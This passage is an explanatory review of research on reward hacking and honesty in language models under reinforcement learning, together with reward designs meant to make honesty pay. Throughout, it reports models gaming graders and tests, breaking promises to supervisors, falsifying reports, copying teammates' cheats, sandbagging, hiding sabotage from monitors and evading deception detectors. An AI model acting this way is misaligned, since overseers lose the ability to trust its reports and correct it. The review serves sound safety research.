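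In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt studied how capability affects reward hacking. In one of their simulations, a network controlled a car joining a highway. The reward was the average speed of all cars, although the real aim was to keep journey times short. Smaller networks let the car join, but larger ones learned to stop it on the ramp, which let the highway traffic move faster but left the car stuck. In some of their tests, performance on the real aim dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold.

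Recent results don't show such a simple link between capability and hacking. Deng and colleagues could use runs of a much smaller model to predict when the 4-billion-parameter model would start hacking, so no sharp threshold seems to have separated the two. On Wu and Tang's easier problems, the better problem-solver was the one that stayed honest.

### How much a flat curve can show

If hacking has stayed near zero for a long time, a developer can estimate how soon it could become common. Suppose none of the latest 10,000 sampled answers contains a hack. The true rate is then below 0.03%, at 95% confidence. In the two-answer model with ηD = 1, a hack at that rate would need about 3,300 more steps to reach 10% of answers, so a sample without hacks gives some reassurance about the next thousand steps.

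The estimate is less reassuring if training on other prompts also makes the hack more likely, because even a small effect of this kind can make the hack appear within a few hundred steps. The estimate also assumes that the detector recognizes the hack and that the sampled prompts include those where the hack would appear.

Doubling the length of a run adds limited information. In the two-answer model, a run of 1,000 steps would reveal hacks that started at about 0.1% or more, and doubling it to 2,000 steps would only lower that threshold to about 0.05%.

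A falling learning rate can also flatten a curve. Deng and colleagues lowered theirs along a cosine curve, as many developers do. If the rate falls to zero at the end, the last quarter of the steps contributes only about 2.5% of the run's total learning rate, so the model can change very little in that quarter, even if hacking would earn a high reward. If a developer later resumed training at the full rate, hacking could rise soon afterwards.

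A flat curve alone also can't show why hacking is absent. The grader may not reward it, or the model may not have discovered it. In the rubric experiments, the researchers knew that a bonus was available, so they could conclude that the model had not yet learned to collect it. A developer using an ordinary grader may not know whether it rewards any hack. Even when the reason for a flat curve is understood, the result applies only to the model and training set-up that produced it, and a new problem order or a longer reward horizon could change it.

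### From reward hacking to lying elsewhere

Learning to hack rewards can make a model less honest even on tasks where no one has rewarded lying. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about possible hacks, then trained it on programming tasks that Anthropic had used in real training and knew to be exploitable. As the model learned to hack, it also became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage work in unrelated tests. Later safety training improved its behaviour in ordinary conversations, but much of the problem remained in agentic tasks.

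The spread was much smaller when the training instructions said that hacking was acceptable. What a model learns from a hack may therefore depend on whether the hack breaks a rule. Because the researchers had told the model about the hacks, the experiment doesn't show how long a model would take to find them by itself.

OpenAI reported a milder spread in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. It compared two copies of a model from the o3-mini family, trained on the same kind of programming tasks but with different graders. The copy with a weak grader, which missed changes to the tests, hacked about 80% of the time by the end of training, while the copy with a stricter grader hardly ever hacked.

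Both copies scored 0% on a test for malicious or illegal suggestions. But the hacking copy was more likely to answer confidently when a question required tools it didn't have, and to remove safety checks that got in the way of its task. Both kinds of misbehaviour became more common in the hacking copy as training continued, and less common in the other. Because the two copies were at the same training step, the amount of training doesn't explain the difference between them. Whether more reinforcement learning made the model more or less deceptive depended on the grader.

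The spread was also selective. The hacking copy did not become more likely to make up facts about events that happened after its training data ended, though GPT-4o did after OpenAI fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples of hacking.

The 2026 survey suggests that hacking spreads because the model learns a general strategy of satisfying the grader instead of doing the task. Measurements of internal activity support this idea only partly. Wu and Tang used pairs of everyday sentences to find directions in their models' internal activity that corresponded to taking shortcuts and to deceiving. Activity along the shortcut direction rose closely with hacking, but activity along the deception direction followed it less consistently, so hacking in these models may have been more like cutting corners than lying.

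*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) provides a more direct test. It pushed a model's activity toward or away from a direction linked to hacking, then measured how often the model lied in six other scenarios. Between the strongest push away from hacking and the strongest push toward it, the rate of lying rose from 25% to 90% in one scenario and from 10% to 70% in another. The margins of error are wide, and the effect was not general. In a scenario about a résumé, the model lied between 60% and 90% of the time at every setting, with no clear trend.

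## What more reinforcement learning and greater capability have done to honesty

Researchers can study how longer training affects honesty by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in the same training run. In July 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* reported on four checkpoints that OpenAI saved while training its reasoning model o3. The paper came from a team at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. If the mix of tasks stayed roughly constant, the differences between checkpoints come from the amount of training.

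### Two copies with opposite beliefs

The team asked whether a checkpoint's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Reading the model's written reasoning isn't enough to answer this, because a model may act on a belief without writing it down. Stating the grader's preference in the prompt has drawbacks too, because the model may not believe the statement or may treat it as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated the statement as a test, saw a conflict between a grader and users, and sided with the users.

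The team therefore changed the belief through further training. A language model wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles, internal memos and blog posts, set in a world where the grader rewards one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. The researchers then trained a copy of the checkpoint to predict this text, as in pretraining. The documents describe only what each party wants. If they had also shown AI models complying, the copy might have imitated those models without caring about the grader.

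A second copy of the same checkpoint trains on documents in which the two parties have swapped preferences. The team then measures R, the share of answers that show a given behaviour, in both copies. The grader's influence is

log-odds of R when the grader wants the behaviour and leadership doesn't − log-odds of R when leadership wants it and the grader doesn't.

A positive gap means the grader influences the model more than the other party does. A gap of zero means both have equal influence, which may be none.

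The researchers gave two parties opposite preferences because documents about a single party gave misleading results. In one early test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that EU law favored a certain coding style. It reasoned that leadership must endorse the law, and adopted the style. A model might likewise do what a grader wants because it assumes that users want the same thing. It can't reasonably assume this if it has learned that users want the opposite.

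To check the method, the team trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each to please a different party: the grader, users or leadership. The method identified the right party for the grader and leadership versions. For the version trained to please users, the grader still came out slightly ahead on three of four tests, perhaps because the original model already favored the grader. The method is therefore more reliable for tracking change between related models than for ranking the parties within one model.

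### A promise to a supervisor

In the main honesty test, the model has a coding task that it can finish only with a restricted editing tool. A supervisor will grant access if the model promises never to use the tool. The model can then keep the promise and fail the task, or break the promise and finish. The table shows how often the earliest and latest checkpoints broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards task completion | Documents: grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
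|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The odds of a broken promise were higher with the first set of documents than with the second, by a factor of about 2 for the early checkpoint and almost 70 for the late one. In one run, which the team picked as a clear example, the late checkpoint wrote "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor" in its reasoning and then broke the promise.

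More training made the model's honesty depend much more on what it believed the grader would reward. With documents in which the grader rewards honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one.

The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it trained on any of the documents, so they did not raise the rate to that level. The documents about rewarded task completion left its rate nearly unchanged, while those about rewarded honesty cut it sharply. Both sets pushed the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting point. The researchers suspect that reading so much about honesty and promises made both checkpoints more inclined to keep their word. Since both sets contained text about honesty, the evidence for reward-seeking is the difference between the copies trained on each.

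A difference of 78 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. Each rate comes from about 300 attempts, and when the team repeated a similar fine-tuning run five times on a smaller model, the results stayed within six points of each other.

In a second test, the model had to falsify regulatory reports or face negative consequences. The grader's preference again made little difference to the early checkpoint and a large difference to the late one. But the team ran the honesty tests on only these two checkpoints, so the results don't show whether the dependence grew steadily or appeared suddenly.

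The late checkpoint's behaviour depended on documents that contained no examples of lying and did not reward it. A slow strategic gradient therefore does little to keep a model honest once the model can infer from its beliefs which answer would get more reward. The same ability can make a model more honest, but only where it believes that the grader rewards honesty.

### The trend in coding style

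The researchers also applied the method to three choices with no moral content, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. They used four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, EU law. With three choices, six pairs of parties and two directions for each pair, they trained 36 copies of every checkpoint and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

On average, the grader's influence rose relative to that of users, leadership and EU law between the early and late checkpoints. The estimated probability of a rise was practically 1 for each comparison. The gaps among the other three changed much less, so the model had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

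The grader's influence relative to users rose strongly on short Python problems and on the promise task, but it probably fell in coding tasks built around a moral dilemma. The team doesn't know why the trend was weaker on some tasks.

One rival explanation is that later checkpoints recalled the documents better. On ten of the task sets, the share of answers mentioning the documents' content rose from about 1% to 11% among those with the longest reasoning. The researchers repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly. The grader's influence still rose on average, but this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on any of those sets. The researchers also found a rise when they compared answers with similar amounts of reasoning. These checks concern coding style, so better recall could still explain part of the difference on the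 honesty tests.

The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the fine-tuning may have changed more than the intended beliefs. The same paper reports some related evidence from another developer, Anthropic, which found that its model Claude Fable 5 represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to exploit, and that this difference grew during training. When Anthropic pushed the model's internal activity away from its representation of the grader, the training reward fell.

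Training that rewards hacks also seems to increase reward-seeking. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, trained gpt-oss-120b and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks where they could earn reward by editing the tests. The Apollo and OpenAI team then measured how much the grader's preference shifted one coding choice. The average shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

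This comparison holds the starting model fixed but doesn't isolate the amount of training. To do that, researchers would also need a copy trained for equally long under a grader it couldn't exploit. The flaw in the grader may matter more than the number of training steps, as it did when OpenAI compared two copies of an o3-mini model.

### More reasoning without more training

Longer training often teaches models to reason for longer, and the longer reasoning could itself affect honesty. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind by varying how long already trained models reasoned before answering. In one dilemma, a manager praises someone for a colleague's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the person praised a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. The model has to recommend either honesty or deception.

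The researchers tested Gemma, Qwen and Olmo models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, along with Gemini 3 Flash. They measured each model's preference without letting it reason. In other trials, they asked it to reason for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences, or with no set length. Without reasoning, the models preferred the honest option about 80% of the time, and less often when honesty required a greater sacrifice. Reasoning made them more likely to recommend honesty, and longer reasoning generally had a larger effect.

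The written arguments don't fully explain the improvement. Yuan and colleagues gave another model the reasoning with the decision removed and asked it to predict the recommendation. It was right about 97% of the time when the recommendation was honest but only about 53% of the time, close to chance, when it was deceptive. They propose that deceptive answers occupy smaller and less stable regions of a model's internal states, so almost any extended reasoning tends to lead back to honesty.

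Some of their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. When they sampled new answers to the same dilemma, deceptive answers changed to honest ones at a far higher rate than the reverse. But this has to happen whenever honest answers are more common. Two independent answers to one dilemma are as likely to be honest then deceptive as deceptive then honest, so if 80% of all answers are honest, a deceptive answer is four times as likely to change as an honest one.

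In a better test, the researchers had the model answer after each sentence of its reasoning, using equal numbers of cases that ended in honesty and in deception. Stretches in which the model would have answered honestly lasted longer than deceptive ones, which supports their idea more directly.

None of this conflicts with the o3 results. Yuan and colleagues varied reasoning length in finished models and never rewarded a recommendation, so their work can't show what more reinforcement learning would do. The effect of reasoning probably also depends on what the model reasons about. In the dilemmas, the models often weighed the pros and cons of being honest, while the late o3 checkpoint sometimes reasoned about what the grader would reward.

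A strongly worded goal can have a similar effect. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* (2025) found that GPT-5 was deceptive in 3% of runs with a weakly worded goal and 21% with a strongly worded one. In the latter runs, the model typically reasoned that the goal overrode its usual policy of honesty.

### Fifty steps on the company's side

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (August 2026) is a benchmark that provides a small test of whether rewarding a company's interests teaches a model to lie. The model plays a customer-service agent, and the customer is owed something the company would rather not provide, such as a refund to a card. The company's private instructions give the agent a reason to withhold it but never tell the agent to lie. Before the conversation, the model answers a neutral question about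 what the policy requires. The researchers score only cases in which it answers correctly, so ignorance of what the customer is owed can't explain a denial.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO for 50 steps, rewarding the outcome the company preferred. The model lied in 51% of cases before training and 53% afterwards. The 95% interval for the change was −6 to +10 percentage points. Supervised training on dialogues that favored the company, and training on pairs of better and worse dialogues, didn't clearly increase lying either; the largest rise was 8 points (interval −1 to +15). Supervised training on dialogues in which the customer got what they were owed clearly reduced lying, by 11 points.

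The comparison isolates the effect of training better than most, because it uses the same model before and after. But the model trained for only 50 steps, at a hundredth of the learning rate used for supervised training and with only four attempts per prompt. It earned the reward in roughly 20% of attempts. At that rate, about 41% of the groups of four would contain no rewarded attempt and so give no information about how to earn the reward. The reward also depended on the final action rather than on the lie itself, and an agent can refuse a refund without saying anything false. A longer run could easily have a different result.

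### Lying more often and lying better

The same experiments measured both how often a model lies and how often its lies succeed. In most of the benchmark's domains, a lie counts as successful if the simulated customer doesn't detect it and the agent withholds what the customer is owed. The researchers used a judge model to label dialogues as deceptive or not, then trained Llama on selected ones. After training, Llama didn't clearly lie more or less often under the company's incentive, but in separate dialogues without that incentive, the share of lies that succeeded rose from 41% to 77%.

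When the researchers selected honest dialogues instead, the success rate rose almost as much, to 76%, so the first increase doesn't show that rewarding lies makes a model better at lying. The researchers attribute the rise to training on this kind of dialogue in general. The size of the first increase is also very uncertain, with an interval of 11 to 63 percentage points.

The benchmark's results for 18 existing models allow a rough comparison of older or smaller models with newer or larger ones. These figures are for customers who start with medium trust in the agent:

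| Model | Cases with a lie | Lies that succeeded | Cases with a successful lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13% | 63% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 38% | 17% | about 6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41% | 42% | about 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 33% | about 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 32% | about 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33% | 19% | about 6% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash lied three times as often as its predecessor but deceived customers about as often. The larger Llama lied less, and a smaller share of its lies worked. The success rates are based on only 8 to 33 lies per model, and the larger Llama's lies succeeded much more often than the smaller one's when customers were more trusting. GPT-5.5 never lied without being told to, and Claude Opus 4.8 hardly ever did. These comparisons don't suggest that stronger models generally lie more or lie better. They also can't isolate the effect of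 scale, because developers change the data and later training between versions.

*Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, presented at ICLR 2026, found that some models responded to harmful requests not by refusing but by giving answers that sounded harmful and contained subtle errors that made them useless. More capable models were better at this, but how often models did it varied unpredictably, even within one model family, and the researchers found no apparent cause.

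The false answers fooled every output-based monitor the researchers tested, although simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity could detect them reliably. This kind of lie may prevent harm, but models could use the same skill for other purposes. The skill also makes honesty harder to measure, because a stronger model's lies are more likely to escape a test based only on its answers.

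### Scores from newer models

On several published measures, newer and more capable models are more honest. In 2025, Ren and colleagues found that models trained with more computing power tended to be less honest under pressure. But on MASK, the benchmark they used, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4% for honesty, compared with 90.3% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. The Mythos Preview score comes from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the model's system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model).

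The change is larger when models summarize their own coding work. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) reports a dishonest summary rate of 4.6% for the newer system and 65.2% for Sonnet 4.6. Progress was less clear in Anthropic's automated tests of misaligned behaviour, including deception, where Mythos 5 scored low but about the same as Opus 4.8.

At OpenAI, the trend seems to have reversed between GPT-5.6 Sol and the more capable GPT-6 Astra. In June 2026, the evaluation group METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated on one of its test set-ups. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The flags cover more than dishonesty, but they provide no evidence that greater capability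 made the model's behaviour worse.

Astra is also harder to monitor than Sol. It has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra misbehaves less often but could conceal misbehaviour better.

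None of these comparisons shows that honesty survives more reinforcement learning or greater scale without other changes. OpenAI attributes Astra's improvement to changes ranging from the pretraining data to how it grades answers during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's models also differ in more than size or training length. The scores do show that developers can make a model both more capable and more honest on these tests.

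Comparing GPT-5 with its "helpful-only" version, which developers use to see how the model behaves without its usual safety training, better shows how much that training matters. In Apollo's 2025 test, the helpful-only version almost always deceived, even with the weakly worded goal that led the ordinary model to deceive in only 3% of runs. The honesty of released models may therefore depend heavily on training that the o3 checkpoints never had.

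High scores on honesty tests are also harder to interpret if a model seeks reward, because such a model would do well whenever it recognized the test and believed that honesty would score highly. OpenAI warns that not observing failures doesn't establish that Astra is reliable in other settings, and says readers should take the model's awareness of evaluations into account.

### One accepted cheat

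A model's behaviour can also change abruptly with no further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could report the faulty test, submit correct code that failed it, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. An agent that cheats misrepresents its code as a solution unless it discloses what it did.

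Agents based on GPT-5.6 Luna cheated in 7% of cases when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a shared record of teammates' submissions. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The weights never changed, so the difference came from what the agents had read.

Approval of cheating and examples of it both seem to have led agents to cheat. A single sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat, even though they had seen no cheating. But rejecting a cheat didn't stop other agents from copying it, because the rejected code still showed them how to pass the faulty test. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

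Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbors. Vaid planted one cheater in every network. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On one problem, the share of cheaters grew from 11% to 30% over three further rounds, but stayed at 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On another problem, cheating didn't spread to any of the 3,055 agents.

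Capability doesn't explain which models were susceptible. An accepted cheat raised the rate from 9% to 86% in GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% in the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain the gap between models, but tested only one Anthropic model. In another 2026 experiment that Vaid cites, the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

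The effect lasted only while the earlier conversation remained in the agent's context. When agents started a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes from the first agent, the rates were 39% and 32%.

Reinforcement learning could make the change last longer. If agents trained in teams and could see each other's accepted work, one successful cheat might make a rare lie common within a single round instead of over hundreds of steps. The algorithm would then have many examples of the lie to reinforce. Nobody has yet tested whether agents trained this way would keep cheating when they worked alone.

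## Making honesty pay, and telling which kind a model has

A developer can try to change the rewards so that honest answers earn the most, instead of relying on training not to find a rewarded lie. This worked in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, where no run collapsed if honest verdicts earned more on average than bluffs. Such rewards are harder to arrange when the grader can't check everything the model says.

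### Scoring a stated probability

Suppose a model assigns a 70% chance to a program being correct and has to report a probability, q. The Brier score gives it a penalty of (1 − q)² if the program is correct and q² if it isn't. Reporting 70% gives an average penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, compared with 0.30 for reporting 100% and 0.25 for reporting 50%. In general, the average penalty is 0.21 + (q − 0.7)², which is lowest when the model reports the probability it assigns. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

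Some rules that look reasonable lack this property. Suppose the penalty were the distance between q and the outcome (1 or 0). For a claim with a 70% chance of being true, the average penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%. Training on that penalty would teach the model to overstate its confidence.

A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if someone checks the outcome and chooses what to check independently of the model's answer.

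### When the report decides what gets checked

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, studied what happens when it does. In their set-up, a model answers a question, then rates from 0 to 1 how much each part of the question influenced its answer. A verifier can test a part by changing it several times and measuring the fraction of changes that alter the answer. The penalty is the squared difference between the rating and that fraction. Every test takes extra queries, so the verifier can run only a few, and testing the parts that the model rates as most important seems sensible.

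This rewards the model for hiding what influenced its answer. Suppose altering either of two parts of a question has a 90% chance of changing the answer, and the verifier tests one part by altering it three times. A model that honestly rates both parts at 90% loses 0.03 on average, because three trials can't come out at exactly 90%. A model that rates both at zero loses nothing, because the verifier then tests neither.

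The remedy is to reserve some tests for parts chosen without regard to the ratings. If 10% of the testing budget is reserved this way, the model that rates everything at zero loses 0.084 on average, while the honest one still loses 0.03. Zhang and colleagues prove that honesty beats complete suppression once the reserved share exceeds some minimum. By their formula, the minimum is about 4% in this example. It would be 25% if each part changed the answer only half the time, because the tests would be noisier and a rating of zero would be less wrong.

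The theorem compares honesty only with hiding everything, so the researchers also calculated the best ratings for 4,000 recorded answers. When the tests followed the ratings, the best strategy hid 37% of the parts by rating them at zero. With a 10% reserve, about 98% of the best ratings were truthful. Adding a bonus for each tested part the model had listed caused the opposite problem by rewarding it for listing parts that had no influence.

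They then asked five commercial models to choose among ready-made reports and told them to maximize their reward. When the prompt stated the average reward for each report, the models nearly always chose the report with the highest, which meant hiding their influences if the tests followed the ratings and reporting them truthfully if the tests didn't. When the prompt only described the checking rule, the models chose the highest-reward report much less often.

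Some present honesty may therefore exist only because models haven't noticed that hiding something would earn more. A more capable model might work this out from the rule, and long reinforcement learning might teach it by trial and error. But noticing incentives can also make models more honest. When the rewards weren't stated, the models chose the truthful report much less often, even where it would have earned the most.

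A wrong rating isn't always dishonest. In one case, a model judged that John was better at math than Helen and rated the influence of gender at zero, although changing the gender changed its answer. The model may not have known that gender affected its answer. The score rewards accurate ratings, so it rewards honesty only to the extent that a model knows what influences its answers.

### Rewards without an answer key

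When nobody can check an answer, peer prediction, a method from economics, can still reward it for how well it helps predict other people's answers.

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied this to language models. Several models answer the same question. Another model, the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer before and after seeing a second model's answer. The second model's reward is the change in the logarithm of that probability. If its answer raises the estimate from 20% to 40%, the reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. A misleading answer that lowers the estimate from 20% to 10% gets a reward of about -0.69.

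Qiu and colleagues prove that no model can gain by lying when all the others are honest. This assumes that the models and experts share prior beliefs about which answers tend to go together. A second theorem allows those beliefs to differ within limits, and shows that a lone liar can gain very little if the beliefs all come from one common distribution and there are many models and experts. Neither theorem covers models that lie together.

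To test the method in training, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers, using the peer-prediction scores to mark the better answer in each pair. The answers came from four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive. Although the expert had only 135 million parameters, this training restored most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model judge the answers directly. Because they measured accuracy, the result is stronger evidence about truthfulness than about honesty.

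The reward can also favor deception. In a test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one model was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when half the models were deceptive. This could matter in long training runs if the models being compared are all copies of the one in training. A lie that became common in one copy would become common in all of them, and the reward might then favor it.

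In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove that learning converges to honest reports in a related game, where several models judge whether answers are correct. For each pair of judges, the reward rule counts how often each combination of verdicts occurs on two sets of tasks, giving one 2-by-2 table per set, and multiplies the two tables' determinants.

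For example, suppose that in each set two honest judges both accept two answers and both reject two others. Each determinant is 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4, so the payment is 16. If one judge accepts everything, both determinants and the payment are zero. But if one judge reverses every verdict, both determinants are −4 and the payment is still 16, so consistent lying earns as much as honesty.

The proof of convergence assumes that the judges start close to honest reporting and stay close to it, which rules out the reversed verdicts. Honesty in this game therefore depends on both the reward and where training starts. The proof also assumes that the judges' errors are independent given the truth, which is doubtful for models trained on similar text.

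### A separate reward for confessing

Developers can also leave the reward for the main answer unchanged and add a separate one for admitting what the model did. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2025 by training models to write a confession after the main answer. The honesty reward didn't depend on how well the model had done the task, and the confessions missed few cases of misbehaviour.

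The rewards for the task and the confession need to be separate. Suppose a model earns 1 point by tampering with its tests and would lose that point by admitting it. Reinforcement learning then favors silence. If the model instead keeps that point whatever it admits, and earns another for a true confession, confessing earns 2 points and denying earns 1. The main answer can still be dishonest, because cheating and confessing earns as much as doing the task properly and reporting that. The incentive to confess also lasts only as long as the confession's grader can recognize a false denial.

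The same weights produce both the answers and the confessions, so training one may affect the other. Chaurasia, Tan and Li found a large side effect when they trained models to copy examples of admitting errors, without using a reward. They trained one version of GPT-4.1 to admit wrong answers that the original model never gave. It also admitted to hidden goals in unrelated tasks, but it gave wrong answers to 48% of factual questions that the original model had answered correctly.

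A second version trained on the model's own mistakes and got only 11% of those questions wrong, but its honesty hardly carried over to new settings. When a prompt told it to conceal its mistakes, it said it had made one only 5 percentage points more often when its answer was wrong than when it was right, compared with 48 points for the first version. These results come from one model and mostly one run per version, but they suggest that a model can confess honestly on its training task and not elsewhere.

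Training a model against a detector that looks for deception in its internal activity doesn't reliably make the model honest either. *The Obfuscation Atlas* found that models may learn to evade the detector unless the detector and KL penalties are strong enough.

### Graders that miss lies

The main objection to all of these rewards is that graders are still imperfect, and a capable model may learn their errors. Suppose an honest answer earns 0.8 points on average, while a lie earns 1 point if the grader misses it and nothing if the grader catches it. If the grader catches 30% of lies, lying earns 0.7 on average, so the reward favors honesty. But a more capable model may learn to tell only the lies the grader tends to miss. If the grader catches 10% of those, lying earns 0.9 on average, so the reward favors lying even though the grader is no worse than before.

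The developer could subtract points for every lie the grader catches. But if the grader caught only 1% of lies, the penalty would have to exceed 19 points, and the model would lose the same amount whenever the grader mistook an honest answer for a lie.

The record of a training run isn't enough to reveal such errors. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves this by comparing a case where every answer the grader accepts is right with one where some are wrong. The grader gives the same rewards in both cases, so the model's updates and the record are the same too. To tell the cases apart, someone has to find out another way whether the accepted answers are right.

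They also trained a small model to rewrite strings of digits, using a grader that checked only the last two. Each prompt included a hint that was correct only in those two digits. By the end of ordinary training, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. In another run, the researchers checked a random quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to adjust the updates. That model's answers were correct 95.2% of the time. Imperfect graders are therefore no reason to give up on rewarding honesty, but the checks in this experiment were always right. If human auditors consistently missed the same kind of error, a model could learn to exploit that as well.

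### Measuring a lie's reward

To find out whether the reward supports a model's honesty, a developer can start by using the training grader to score honest and misleading answers to the same training prompts. If the honest answers score higher, the reward supports honesty on those prompts. If the misleading answers score higher and the model still doesn't give them, its honesty rests on training dynamics. When rewards have a standard deviation of about half a point, detecting a difference of 0.05 points at two standard errors takes about 800 answers of each kind.

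The estimate has to reflect the prompts that drive the updates. Bottman and Oblomkov measured a success rate of 0.735 for their 3B coder over all faulty programs, but only 0.67 when they gave more weight to programs on which the model still gave both verdicts. If a working counterexample earned 1.4 times as much reward as a bluff, honesty would earn on average 1.03 times as much as bluffing at the first success rate, but 0.94 times as much at the second.

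This test misses any lie that nobody thought to write. It may also underestimate lies that the model would tell better with practice. Developers would have to repeat the test during training, because the model's success rate at honest answers changes too.

### Starting with a model that sometimes lies

Another test avoids the long wait for a rare lie. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model until it lies in, say, 10% of its answers, then applies the usual reinforcement learning. If the lies disappear, the reward probably favors honesty. If they become more common while the original model stays honest, the original's honesty is dynamics-based. In the earlier two-answer example, starting at 10% would cut the wait from about 1,000 steps to about 27.

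The test can't show how long the original model would stay honest. Training on other prompts may discourage the lie enough to keep it rare if it starts out rare, even though it would spread if it started out common. Fine-tuning a model to lie may also change more than how often it lies. Fine-tuning a second copy on honest answers for equally long would help separate those effects.

Training from several starting rates of honesty is a useful test. If honesty increases from one rate but declines from another, the reward alone doesn't explain the result. In a simple simulation, Moya and colleagues varied the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. Correctness improved when the share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell throughout when it was 50%. The grader rewarded right and wrong answers equally in every case.

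Qiu and colleagues' training run resembles this test, because the model started out deceptive and became more accurate. But the training pairs supplied the better answers, so the result doesn't show that the model would have found them by itself.

### Longer runs and longer horizons

Extending the original run is simpler. If lying becomes common while the grader and the tasks stay the same, the earlier honesty was probably dynamics-based. The developer should still check how much reward lies get at that point, because honesty in some of Bottman and Oblomkov's runs fell sharply and later recovered. Continued honesty is weaker evidence, since a rare lie may need more training steps to become common. Deng and colleagues' simulator could suggest how long to wait for a known kind of cheating, but not for a lie that no detector recognizes.

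Bottman and Oblomkov trained for honesty by cutting a generous reward for it. Cutting the reward could also serve as a test, because the point at which lies start to spread would show how much reward was needed to keep the model honest.

To look for lies with a delayed benefit, researchers could train copies of a model on the same long tasks and change only the weight that later rewards get when training reinforces each action. Changing the length of the tasks instead would also change their difficulty, making the results harder to interpret. If lying spreads only when later rewards get more weight, the model had been honest because training gave too little weight to the later rewards from lying. If honest answers get the most reward at both low and high weights, the model's honesty is incentive-based over that whole range.

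If lying doesn't spread at either horizon, it may bring no extra reward, or the signal may be too noisy for the model to learn from in the time available. To tell which, researchers would need a separate estimate of the delayed benefit. They would also miss benefits that arrive after the longest horizon they tried, and any advantage lying gives a model when developers choose among finished models. The loan experiment with MONA comes close to this design, but it measured covert signals rather than false reports.

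### Changing beliefs about the grader

Researchers can also keep the reward the same and change what the model believes about it, as the o3 experiments did with synthetic documents. If the model becomes less honest when it believes the grader rewards lies, its honesty depends on the reward it expects. If it was honest only because it wrongly believed that honesty was rewarded most, its honesty is dynamics-based.

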